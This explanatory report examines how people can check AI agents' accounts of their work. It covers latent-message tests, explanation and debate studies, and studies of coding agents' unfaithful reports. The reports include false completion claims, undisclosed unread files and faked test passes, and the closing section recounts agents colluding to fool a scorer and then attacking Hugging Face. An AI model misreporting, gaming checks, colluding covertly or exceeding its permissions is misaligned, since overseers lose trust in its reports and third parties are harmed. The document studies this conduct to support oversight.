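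In the main test, the first agent knows which of ten slots someone has asked for. The second has a table with a code for every slot but doesn't know which one is wanted. The first agent has to tell the second which slot it is, so that the second can look up the code and send it back. With each example's own messages, the first agent gave the correct code in 100.0% of 1,024 examples. It was correct in 9.8% with no message, about the same as guessing, and in 0.0% with messages from other examples.

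Gazzaev and colleagues then changed an entry in the second agent's table and left the first agent's information alone. The first agent's answer switched to the new code every time. The vectors were the only connection between the agents, so the reply must have contained the code, and the first agent must have used it.

A much smaller model gave a less clear result on a similar task. Changing a fact on the sender's side changed the receiver's answer in 89.4% of examples, but only 72.9% of the answers matched the new fact. In about one in six examples, the receiver switched to some other answer. A change in behaviour is therefore weaker evidence for an account than a change to the particular answer the account implies.

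The effect also appeared with ordinary science questions, where each agent had one of the two facts needed. Accuracy was 80.8% with the right messages, 72.6% without messages and 46.8% with messages from other questions. Removing the messages therefore lowered accuracy by about 8 points, while swapping them lowered it by 34. The 34-point drop includes the damage that false information does, so it doesn't measure how much the agents gained by communicating.

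Each message consists of four vectors of 128 numbers, at 16 bits per number. Its capacity is

$$4 \times 128 \times 16 = 8{,}192 \text{ bits},$$

but identifying one of ten slots takes only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, or about 0.04% of that. The other bits may be unused, or they may contain something that this task never brings out. Gazzaev and colleagues warn that such vectors could include sensitive information even if people can't read them.

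These messages were easier to explain than A's vector would be. During training, the researchers rewarded the add-on for preserving the slot and the code, so they knew in advance what the messages should contain. They also trained a separate add-on for each task, and early attempts to reuse one elsewhere brought no detectable benefit.

### Turning an account into a prediction

Suppose agent A knows which slot is wanted, agent B has the table, and B replies with the code R. An explainer says, "A told B that slot 7 was wanted." In B's table, slot 7 is on the fourth line and has the code R, while slot 3 has the code K. Two other accounts fit the reply equally well. A might have asked for the code R by name, or B might have ignored A and sent whatever code was on the fourth line of the table.

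The accounts differ in what B should do after a change to the message. The replacement message in the second row comes from an earlier run in which the wanted slot was slot 3 and its code was M.

| Change | "A asked for slot 7" | "A asked for code R" | "B ignored A and sent its fourth line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | R | R | R |
| Replace the message with the one about slot 3 | K | M | R |
| Change slot 7's code from R to T | T | R | T |
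| Move the code P to the fourth line | R | R | P |

The message about slot 3 distinguishes between all three accounts. If B replies with K, it has looked up slot 3 in its present table, as the first account implies. If B were guessing among ten codes, it would reply with K one time in ten, but it would reply correctly to messages about three different slots only one time in a thousand. The test should also include a message from another run in which slot 7 was wanted. If B no longer replies with R, messages from other runs may be disrupting it, and the other results are weaker evidence.

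This is a predictive test like the one Mayne and colleagues used, except that the message changes instead of the question. It doesn't depend on how convincing the account sounds or who gave it, so the same replacements could test accounts from B, an outside model and a verbaliser.

For the timber order, the company can change Northgate's record from late to punctual in A's files, run A again and give B the new vector. If the warning was the reason, B should now be much more likely to choose Northgate, which was cheaper. Say B orders from Halden in 9 of 10 runs with the original vector and 2 of 10 with the new one. The warning clearly matters, but B would sometimes have chosen Halden without it. If these rates are accurate, the chance that the warning made the difference to the original order is at least

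$$\frac{0.9 - 0.2}{0.9} \approx 0.78.$$

To run the test, the company needs A's stored or regenerated vector and a version of B that it can rerun. It also has to insert the vector at the same point in B's work, because timing can affect the result. In the slot-and-table task, a single exchange just before the final answer gave only 10.8% accuracy, because the second agent received the slot too late to look up the code. The company should also run B where a test order can't reach a supplier.

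*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments that insert one of two standard written messages from a partner, one about mutual benefit and one that puts the partner's own interests first. But nobody can directly write a vector that means "Northgate is punctual". If A is no longer available, the company has to use a vector from another order, or build one from an edited description and hope the reconstructor is accurate.

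To find which part of a borrowed vector makes the difference, Zhang and Emu suggest starting with another example's message and restoring pieces of the original. Suppose a score for B's original choice is 1 with the borrowed message and 5 with the original. If restoring one piece raises the score to 4, that piece accounts for $(4-1)/(5-1) = 75\%$ of the difference. This locates the important part of the message, but someone still has to work out what that part means.

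### Replacements that B would never normally receive

Lowe and colleagues warn against deleting A's vector or filling it with zeros, because a network can fail on unfamiliar input even if the message it lost contained nothing useful. This problem can be serious. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the receiver scored 3.7 points lower on MedQA with a message of zeros than with no message at all. Messages of random numbers with a realistic average and spread brought accuracy close to zero on every benchmark.

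If B stopped ordering from Halden after such a change, the manager might conclude that the warning had caused the order, when she had only confused B. Even a genuine vector, if it came from an order for roof tiles with other suppliers, might be as strange to B as random numbers. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues took their replacements from the same batch of questions, so that the receiver got the same set of messages overall and only their pairing with questions changed.

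### Causes that overlap

B may have had a second reason to avoid Northgate, such as an old note in its instructions saying that Northgate delivers late. If someone removes either the note or the warning in A's vector, B still orders from Halden because the other remains. Testing them one at a time therefore makes it appear that neither affects B's choice.

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who study neural networks by changing one part at a time will systematically miss causes when either of two would be enough to produce the effect. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Cheng and colleagues produced a clear case of it with made-up facts. The receiver answered every question correctly when it got the facts only through the cache, and also when it had them as text too. When it had the text, it still made no mistakes after the researchers replaced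 the cache with one from another example.

The manager can detect the overlap by removing the warning and the note together. If B then orders from Northgate, at least one of them was needed. But she can test only what she suspects, and a doctored bid from Halden could have the same effect as the note.

A backup cause is harder to deal with. B might check the company's own delivery log only when A sends no warning. If the warning were removed, B would check the log, find the late deliveries and still order from Halden. The result would suggest that the warning didn't lead to the original order, even though it did. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses how formal theories separate such cases, known as preemption, from overdetermination. The manager should look at what B did before ordering as well as the order itself. A check of the delivery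 log that B didn't make the first time would reveal the backup.

Accounts with several steps need a test of the whole chain. In Mueller's example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him and survives because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, A's vector could have raised a doubt about Halden that led B to ask Halden for a delivery guarantee. B might then have ordered from Halden because of the guarantee, when without the doubt it would have ordered from Halden anyway. An explainer could get both steps right and still mislead the manager by concluding that A's message caused the order.

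### Why A sent the message

All these replacements happen after A has finished, so they can't show whether A relied on the delivery records or on a sentence Halden slipped into its bid.

To investigate A's reasons, the company has to change what A read. It can remove the suspicious sentence, run A again, and compare the orders B places when given the old and new vectors. Comparing only the vectors isn't enough, because they will almost certainly differ, since any change to the input alters the numbers slightly. If B switches to Northgate without the sentence, the sentence influenced the order through A. If nobody kept the bids, the company could still establish that the warning led B to choose Halden, but not whether Halden caused the warning.

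## Experiments on whether people can tell a true account from a false one

Rerunning the agents on altered bids takes time and requires weights and vectors that the company may not have kept, so the manager will often just read the account and decide whether to believe it. Researchers have studied similar decisions by showing people an AI's answer to a question, with or without an explanation, and recording whether they accept the answer.

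The questions have known answers, so researchers can count how often people accept a wrong one. But people in these studies judged answers to questions, not accounts of an exchange between AI systems. The explanations they saw were mostly arguments that an answer is right rather than descriptions of how the model reached it. The results therefore apply to the manager only by analogy. The raters in the study by Vineis and colleagues had a task closer to hers, but their logs covered a single agent and its tools.

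### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search engine. People also relied too much on these explanations when they were wrong.

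Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw an AI's answer to each, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of people's answers that were correct.

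| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why people preferred the wrong answers even without an explanation. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5, so people did slightly better overall but also accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

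*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not make their decisions more accurate. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that people could follow but probably not solve. They showed high-school graduates questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Again, half the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation, or none.

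| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers just as often without the reasoning texts as with them. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that such texts make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Showing arguments for and against gave the best result on wrong answers, but each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so the improvement over showing nothing is about seven judgements.

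People also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the full reasoning texts and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments afterwards and had no part in producing the answers. The manager might likewise find an outside model's tidy account of the timber order more helpful than anything B wrote while placing it.

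### Explanations that a reader can check

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. People clicked in about a quarter of the cases where they had links. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

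Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, so readers could detect the mistake without looking anything up. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, so something else about those questions could explain the difference. If the contradictions did help readers, a more fluent explainer that removes them would make its mistakes harder to notice.

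Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims each to assess. For each claim, the same screen showed an AI's verdict and two documents with evidence that people could open. They could use the verdict or ask for more research. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. Explanations made no clear difference to either figure. These results are only loosely comparable with the earlier studies, because asking for more research is easier than committing to a different answer. Explanations reduced how much people read. Of those who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also had an explanation.

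Explanations can help people correct an AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. With a language model's explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of its incorrect ones. Without explanations, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. The explanations may have helped because LSAT questions contain the material needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step against the text.

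The manager would be in a similar position if her explainer cited log entries and she could open them beside the account. She would need to check that each source supports the claim it accompanies. For example, the explainer might support "A warned that Northgate delivers late" with a link to Northgate's delivery records. If the records show late deliveries, she may feel that she has checked the account, but she has confirmed only that Northgate was late, which was never in dispute. To check whether A warned B, she needs evidence about the vector.

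### One adviser or two opposed ones

When people can't see the evidence, a second adviser might point out what the first one left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of check, called debate, in 2018 to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with human experts, most of them competitive student debaters. A judge who had not read a short story chose between two answers to a question about it. The experts had the story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software certified as genuine. In the comparison, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

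Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which one expert argues without an opponent. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken judgements after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get some key evidence from a dishonest expert. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to reveal that evidence.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story in each round as the experts did, and it rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also bad at defending wrong answers when it argued alone, so there was less deception for an added opponent to expose.

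In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result on the same kind of question with GPT-4-Turbo by keeping the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no adviser, 78% with one and 88% with two. In tests with language models as judges, more persuasive advisers lowered the judges' accuracy when one adviser worked alone and raised it when two debated.

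Judges may be harder to persuade on subjects where they already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) therefore tested people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single adviser.

The newest of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about obscure developments in science and technology. The advisers had no hidden text to quote from. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser.

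The table compares the judges' final accuracy in all of these experiments.

| Questions and advisers | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories, human experts | 74% | 84% |
| Short stories, GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Short stories, GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Science and technology, Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The last result is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. Judges in the debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so changing their minds at random would have improved their score. The 507 participants were also split across five arrangements, and in a group of about 100, a final accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with guessing.

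Both experiments in which debate brought judges above 80% accuracy provided genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right, and the judge could not discover this. If the manager appointed one explainer to defend the account of the timber order and another to attack it, both could quote the log, but they could not quote A's vector in a form she can read, so each might invent a description of it. The opponent could still help by naming a case in which the two accounts predict different orders, which would give the manager a predictive test to run.

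There is reason to be careful about asking another AI to decide who won a debate. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The fall could be due to chance, but they found no general improvement like the one they found in people.

### Questioning the two agents separately

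A and B both took part in the exchange, so the manager could ask each of them why B ordered from Halden, without showing it the other's answer. The debate experiments don't test this arrangement. In those experiments, the researchers assigned opposite answers and made sure one was correct, whereas A and B could both give the same wrong answer.

How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they would make the same mistake. Suppose the manager initially thinks it equally likely that late deliveries were or weren't the reason. Each agent would name them 90% of the time if they were the reason, and 30% of the time if they weren't, since lateness is an obvious guess. If one agent names them, the probability that they were the reason rises to

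$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.3} = 75\%.$$

If both agents name them and their errors are independent, it rises to

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.3^2} = 90\%.$$

But if A and B are copies of one model and always make the same guess, the second answer leaves the probability at 75%.

Different models can also make the same mistake if they have the same information. In LatentMAS, B receives a cache that covers everything A read, so if both agents mention the same late delivery, their agreement doesn't show that A warned B about it. Agents may also agree because they were trained toward the same goal. If the company trained both on whether managers approved their orders, both may tend to give whichever reason makes an order look sensible.

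Letting the agents discuss their answers first could make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues put language models with opposing beliefs on panels of seven. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had different personas in their instructions, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. Discussion didn't help groups of people either. Their accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

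Agreement on a detail that is hard to guess would be better evidence. While both sessions are still open, the manager could ask each agent how many of Northgate's last 20 deliveries were late. If B has never seen the delivery records and picks a number from 0 to 20 at random, it will match A's correct answer about 5% of the time. A match would suggest that the figure reached B through the vector, though B might have ignored it when choosing a supplier. A mismatch would be weaker evidence that the figure didn't reach B, because models often can't report what their hidden states contain.

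The manager can't tell from a disagreement which agent is right, but she can use it to narrow her search. Suppose A says it recommended Halden for its delivery guarantee, while B says A warned about Northgate. The vector may have contained either message, or both, so that is where to look first. If they agree about the warning but B attributes the order to a rule in its instructions, the manager should read the instructions and then replace the message. If A claims to have read this month's delivery records but B claims there were none, she may be able to settle the matter in a minute by checking the log of files that A opened.

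## Field studies of what deployed agents say they did

Agents also give accounts of their work without being asked. When a coding agent finishes a long task, it writes a report, and the programmer who assigned the task often reads nothing else. If the work continues in a new session, the next agent may start from the same report.

Coding agents edit files and run commands, and the software around them logs each step, so researchers can compare an agent's report of its work with a record the agent didn't write. These reports mainly cover what the agent did, which is the easiest of the manager's four claims to check, and the logs are in readable text.

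### Claims that users caught

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for false reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They started from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases where a user challenged a claim in a report and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported, which gave them 395 claims.

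In one case, a user complained that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. After a second complaint, the agent discovered that its new routine threw away every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. A check of the agent's edits would have supported its first report, even though the new code didn't do what the agent claimed.

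Yang and colleagues could classify 339 of the 395 claims. The counts in the table add up to more than 339 because some claims belong in two categories.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", although the agent had sent the finished work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10 |
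| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One audio component was the cause of a silence, when no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A new version was "deployed and healthy", when the health check concerned an older one |

These shares partly reflect what users notice. A programmer soon notices that a program still crashes, but may never question a wrong explanation of why it now works, so faulty explanations could be more common than the table shows. They are also the category closest to the manager's question about why B chose Halden.

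Cases that begin with a complaint also can't show how often agents give false reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' complaints by type and found that 679 of them, or 10.3%, were about agents misrepresenting their actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks went well or contained a false report that the user never discovered.

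### How often reports contain such claims

To better estimate how often reports are unfaithful, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one work report from each where they could. Of the resulting 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicts it or if it claims more than the log establishes. Some claims of the second kind may be true. In one of the cases users caught, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. If it had started, the claim would have been correct, but the agent would still have had no good evidence for it.

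The share could also be too low, because some claims remained unresolved and the annotators may have overlooked others. Yang and colleagues apply it only to these 435 reports, not to the whole collection. SWE-chat covers only programmers who chose to record their sessions in public repositories, so the figure may not hold for a company's private projects.

### Checking a report claim by claim

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a checker that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the log up to that point, but nothing the user wrote afterwards. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence on each, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts and an explanation. The four categories guide the search. For a claim of success, for example, the checker looks at which parts of the task the evidence covers.

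Suppose agent B reports, "I checked all three suppliers' delivery records and ordered from Halden." According to the log, B placed the order but opened only the records for Halden and Orsa. The report looks mostly right as a whole, but checking each claim separately reveals that the one the manager cares about, that B checked Northgate's records, is false.

The researchers compared FaithDetector's verdicts with human labels on 2,356 claims. Precision $P$ is the share of its alarms that were correct, and recall $R$ is the share of unfaithful claims that it caught. The F1 score combines them:

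$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.909 \times 0.870}{0.909 + 0.870} \approx 0.889.$$

The same calculation for faithful claims gives 0.972, and the average of the two is FaithDetector's overall score, 93.06%. As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same report and log and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It scored 80.42%.

The published percentages imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 60 of these and raised about 40 false alarms, while the baseline missed about 195 and raised about 80. In one of its false alarms, FaithDetector flagged an agent's report of a file that an installation command normally creates, because nobody had confirmed that the file existed.

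This is a large improvement for the same model, but it may not come from checking claims separately, because the baseline also had no list of typical errors to look for and no required answer format. Yang and colleagues add that their labels and the detector may share some mistakes.

The scores also leave out every claim that people couldn't settle, including 56 of the 395 (about 14%) that users had challenged. The record was missing files, images or details of the running program, and the researchers couldn't restore the original environment to test the claims. A later test could help only if nothing relevant had changed since. FaithDetector's verdicts are "faithful" and "unfaithful", so the manager would need a third for claims that can't be settled from the log, such as "A's vector contained a warning".

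### What a short report leaves out

A report can also be entirely true but leave out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured this in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions with 355,942 logged actions. Yang and colleagues used the same collection, so the two studies are not independent samples of how agents behave.

The researchers matched each claim in an agent's final message to at most one action in the log. On average, the messages mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the programmer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report hardly helps predict those changes.

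The figure of one in eleven is less alarming given how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. If each claim covers one action, a four-claim report on a 59-action session can mention at most $4/59 \approx 6.8\%$ of the actions, however honest and well written it is. A claim that covers many actions, such as "I updated all 15 files", also counts as a single mention.

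Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then gave a language model only the report and had it list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, editing or running a command. Compared with the log, these lists had an average F1 score of 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length limits this score too. A list of four correct actions from a log of 59 has a precision of 1 but a recall of 4/59, so its F1 score is only 0.127. Both results confirm that a reader learns little about the process from a report, but neither can show whether the agent left out the parts that mattered.

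The most interesting finding concerns agents that depart from their plans. Agents often announce what they will do before starting, so there are three sequences to compare: the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$. Let $C(R,P)$ be the share of the report's steps that also occur in the plan, in the same order, and define $C(R,L)$ likewise for the log. The difference is

$$\text{Rep} = C(R,P) - C(R,L).$$

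For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but skips the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so $\text{Rep} = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A positive value means the report fits the plan better than it fits the work.

The value was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three sequences, and the median was zero. The value rose as agents departed further from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards the plan when the agent has abandoned it.

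Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If an agent carried out its whole plan in order, the log contains every planned step, so any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The difference then can't be positive, whatever the agent wrote. If $D$ is the share of planned steps that the log doesn't contain in the planned order, and $|P|$ and $|R|$ are the lengths of the plan and the report, then

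$$\text{Rep} \le D\,\frac{|P|}{|R|}.$$

The highest possible value therefore rises with $D$. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich corrected for sequence length, but the maximum still depends on $D$. The 38.7% is more useful evidence because those reports did fit the plan better. However, the comparison uses only six broad types of action.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the logs supported 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. The model found support for 66 of them, while a person reading the same logs found support for only 36. One agent had written "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any. Because the two counts were so far apart, the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. FaithDetector uses a much stronger model and did well against human labels, but the manager should still compare any such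 checker with her own reading of a few logs before relying on it.

### Falsehoods and misleading omissions

Most omissions are harmless, since few readers want to read about 59 actions. An omission misleads when it will lead the reader to assume that everything went as requested.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under pressure, includes an example of each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account, but it ran out of permitted queries and deleted nothing. It falsely reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads, which the log directly contradicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add and remove items on Spotify. It made the additions but gave up on the removals after a notice that they could affect its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported the additions without mentioning the removals.

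A checker that looks for evidence of each reported addition will find it. To notice the missing removals, it has to start from the user's request and check what happened to each part. The same applies to the timber order. If the manager asked B to compare three suppliers and B accurately describes only two, only someone who remembers the third will notice the problem.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems under controlled conditions. The researchers gave agents running on 12 models a set of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context.

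By this lenient standard, the agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model then compared the agent's final report with the list of unread files. In 80.4% of the runs with unread files, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. The table shows three of the agents and the total.

| Agent | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Didn't disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
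|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| All 12 | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Checking only for false claims would have caught all 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports but only 8 of Grok-4.6's 62. Grok-4.6 would have seemed the more honest agent, although it misled the reader in a larger share of its incomplete reviews.

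Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, so they could also measure the share that agents failed to report. It was 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. It was even higher, 76.8%, for agents that admitted a gap, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

Another experiment came closer to an exchange between agents. In 1,200 further runs, the researchers either required or forbade the main agent to share the work with subagents, which are other agents that do part of a job and report back. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%, because the agents completed more reviews.

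The main agent in such a team reports partly on work that other agents did. Anthropic acknowledges, as Smyth and colleagues note, that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If agent A opens only two of three delivery histories but tells agent B that it read all three, B can relay A's message faithfully and still give the manager a false account of A's work.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, since a grader who sees only the report may prefer a claim of full coverage to an admission of gaps. OpenAI has tried to counter this, first by rewarding models for admitting that a task was impossible and later with confessions training. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after the first effort, misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The study didn't test what caused the misleading reports.

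Smyth and colleagues logged everything that entered each agent's context, so they could establish that an agent hadn't opened a file. Field studies often can't establish this as clearly. But the researchers chose large collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they used only five tasks. Their rates apply to demanding reviews and don't estimate how often an agent misleads its user in ordinary use.

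### Signs of a false report in the hidden states

All of these checks compare a report with a log. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for signs of a false report in the agent's hidden states. The researchers gave three small open models (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B) tasks that were impossible as stated, for example because a file-reading tool was broken or the required document did not exist. They also included similar tasks that could be done. Of 3,210 runs, 940 ended in a false or misleading report of completion, 839 in an honest report of failure and 1,431 in success.

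MCAIR takes the agent's hidden state at its first step, the average hidden state over its last few steps, and the hidden state just before it writes its report. A simple classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the report will be unfaithful. The classifier doesn't need the report's text, so it can flag a likely unfaithful report before the user sees anything.

The classifier reached F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.80. Its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen unfaithful run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one at least 91% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the language models that judged the runs from the outside, reached an F1 of at most 0.77 and an AUC of at most 0.84.

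Some of this success may come from detecting whether the agent failed, which is easier than detecting whether its report is unfaithful. A classifier that simply flagged every failure would catch all 940 unfaithful runs and wrongly flag the 839 failed runs that were reported honestly. Its F1 score would be about 0.69 and its AUC about 0.82. MCAIR did clearly better, so its hidden states probably contain some information about how the agent will report a failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 is also a weak baseline by late 2026, and Xu and colleagues didn't compare MCAIR with anything like FaithDetector.

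When the risk was high, the system prompted the agent to review its evidence and correct itself. For Qwen3-8B under an instruction not to give up, this lowered the share of unfaithful reports from 80.9% to 19.7%. Replacing that instruction with one to be honest, without the review prompt, lowered the share to 33.1%, and combining the honesty instruction with the prompt lowered it to 9.8%. Xu and colleagues tested the prompt only on impossible tasks, so it is unclear how often it would make an agent deny finishing work that it had finished.

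The classifier didn't always carry over to new kinds of task. When Xu and colleagues left web searches out of the training data, its AUC on them was 0.498 for Qwen3-8B, the same as guessing. A few labelled examples raised it to 0.842. The classifier could also be wrong with high confidence. When Qwen3-14B was asked for an ingredient listed in a presentation that contained only random filler, it answered "Philosopher's Stone" without mentioning the filler, and the classifier put the risk at 0.04%.

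MCAIR could appeal to the timber company because it doesn't require anyone to read A's vector. The company would need access to B's hidden states, a classifier trained for B's model, and labelled examples, which it could make by giving B orders with some of the delivery records missing. But the classifier produces only one number for the whole report. If it flagged B's account, the manager would still have to find the false sentence herself, using a log that she can trust only if no agent has altered it.

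## A real exchange among about 1,200 agents, reconstructed with AI help

In July 2026, some agents altered their own records, and investigators needed other AI agents to read those records. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but from 8 July about 1,200 of them left messages for one another on an internal service they could all reach. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of its production systems. OpenAI says its staff found evidence on 20 July linking the attack to its agents.

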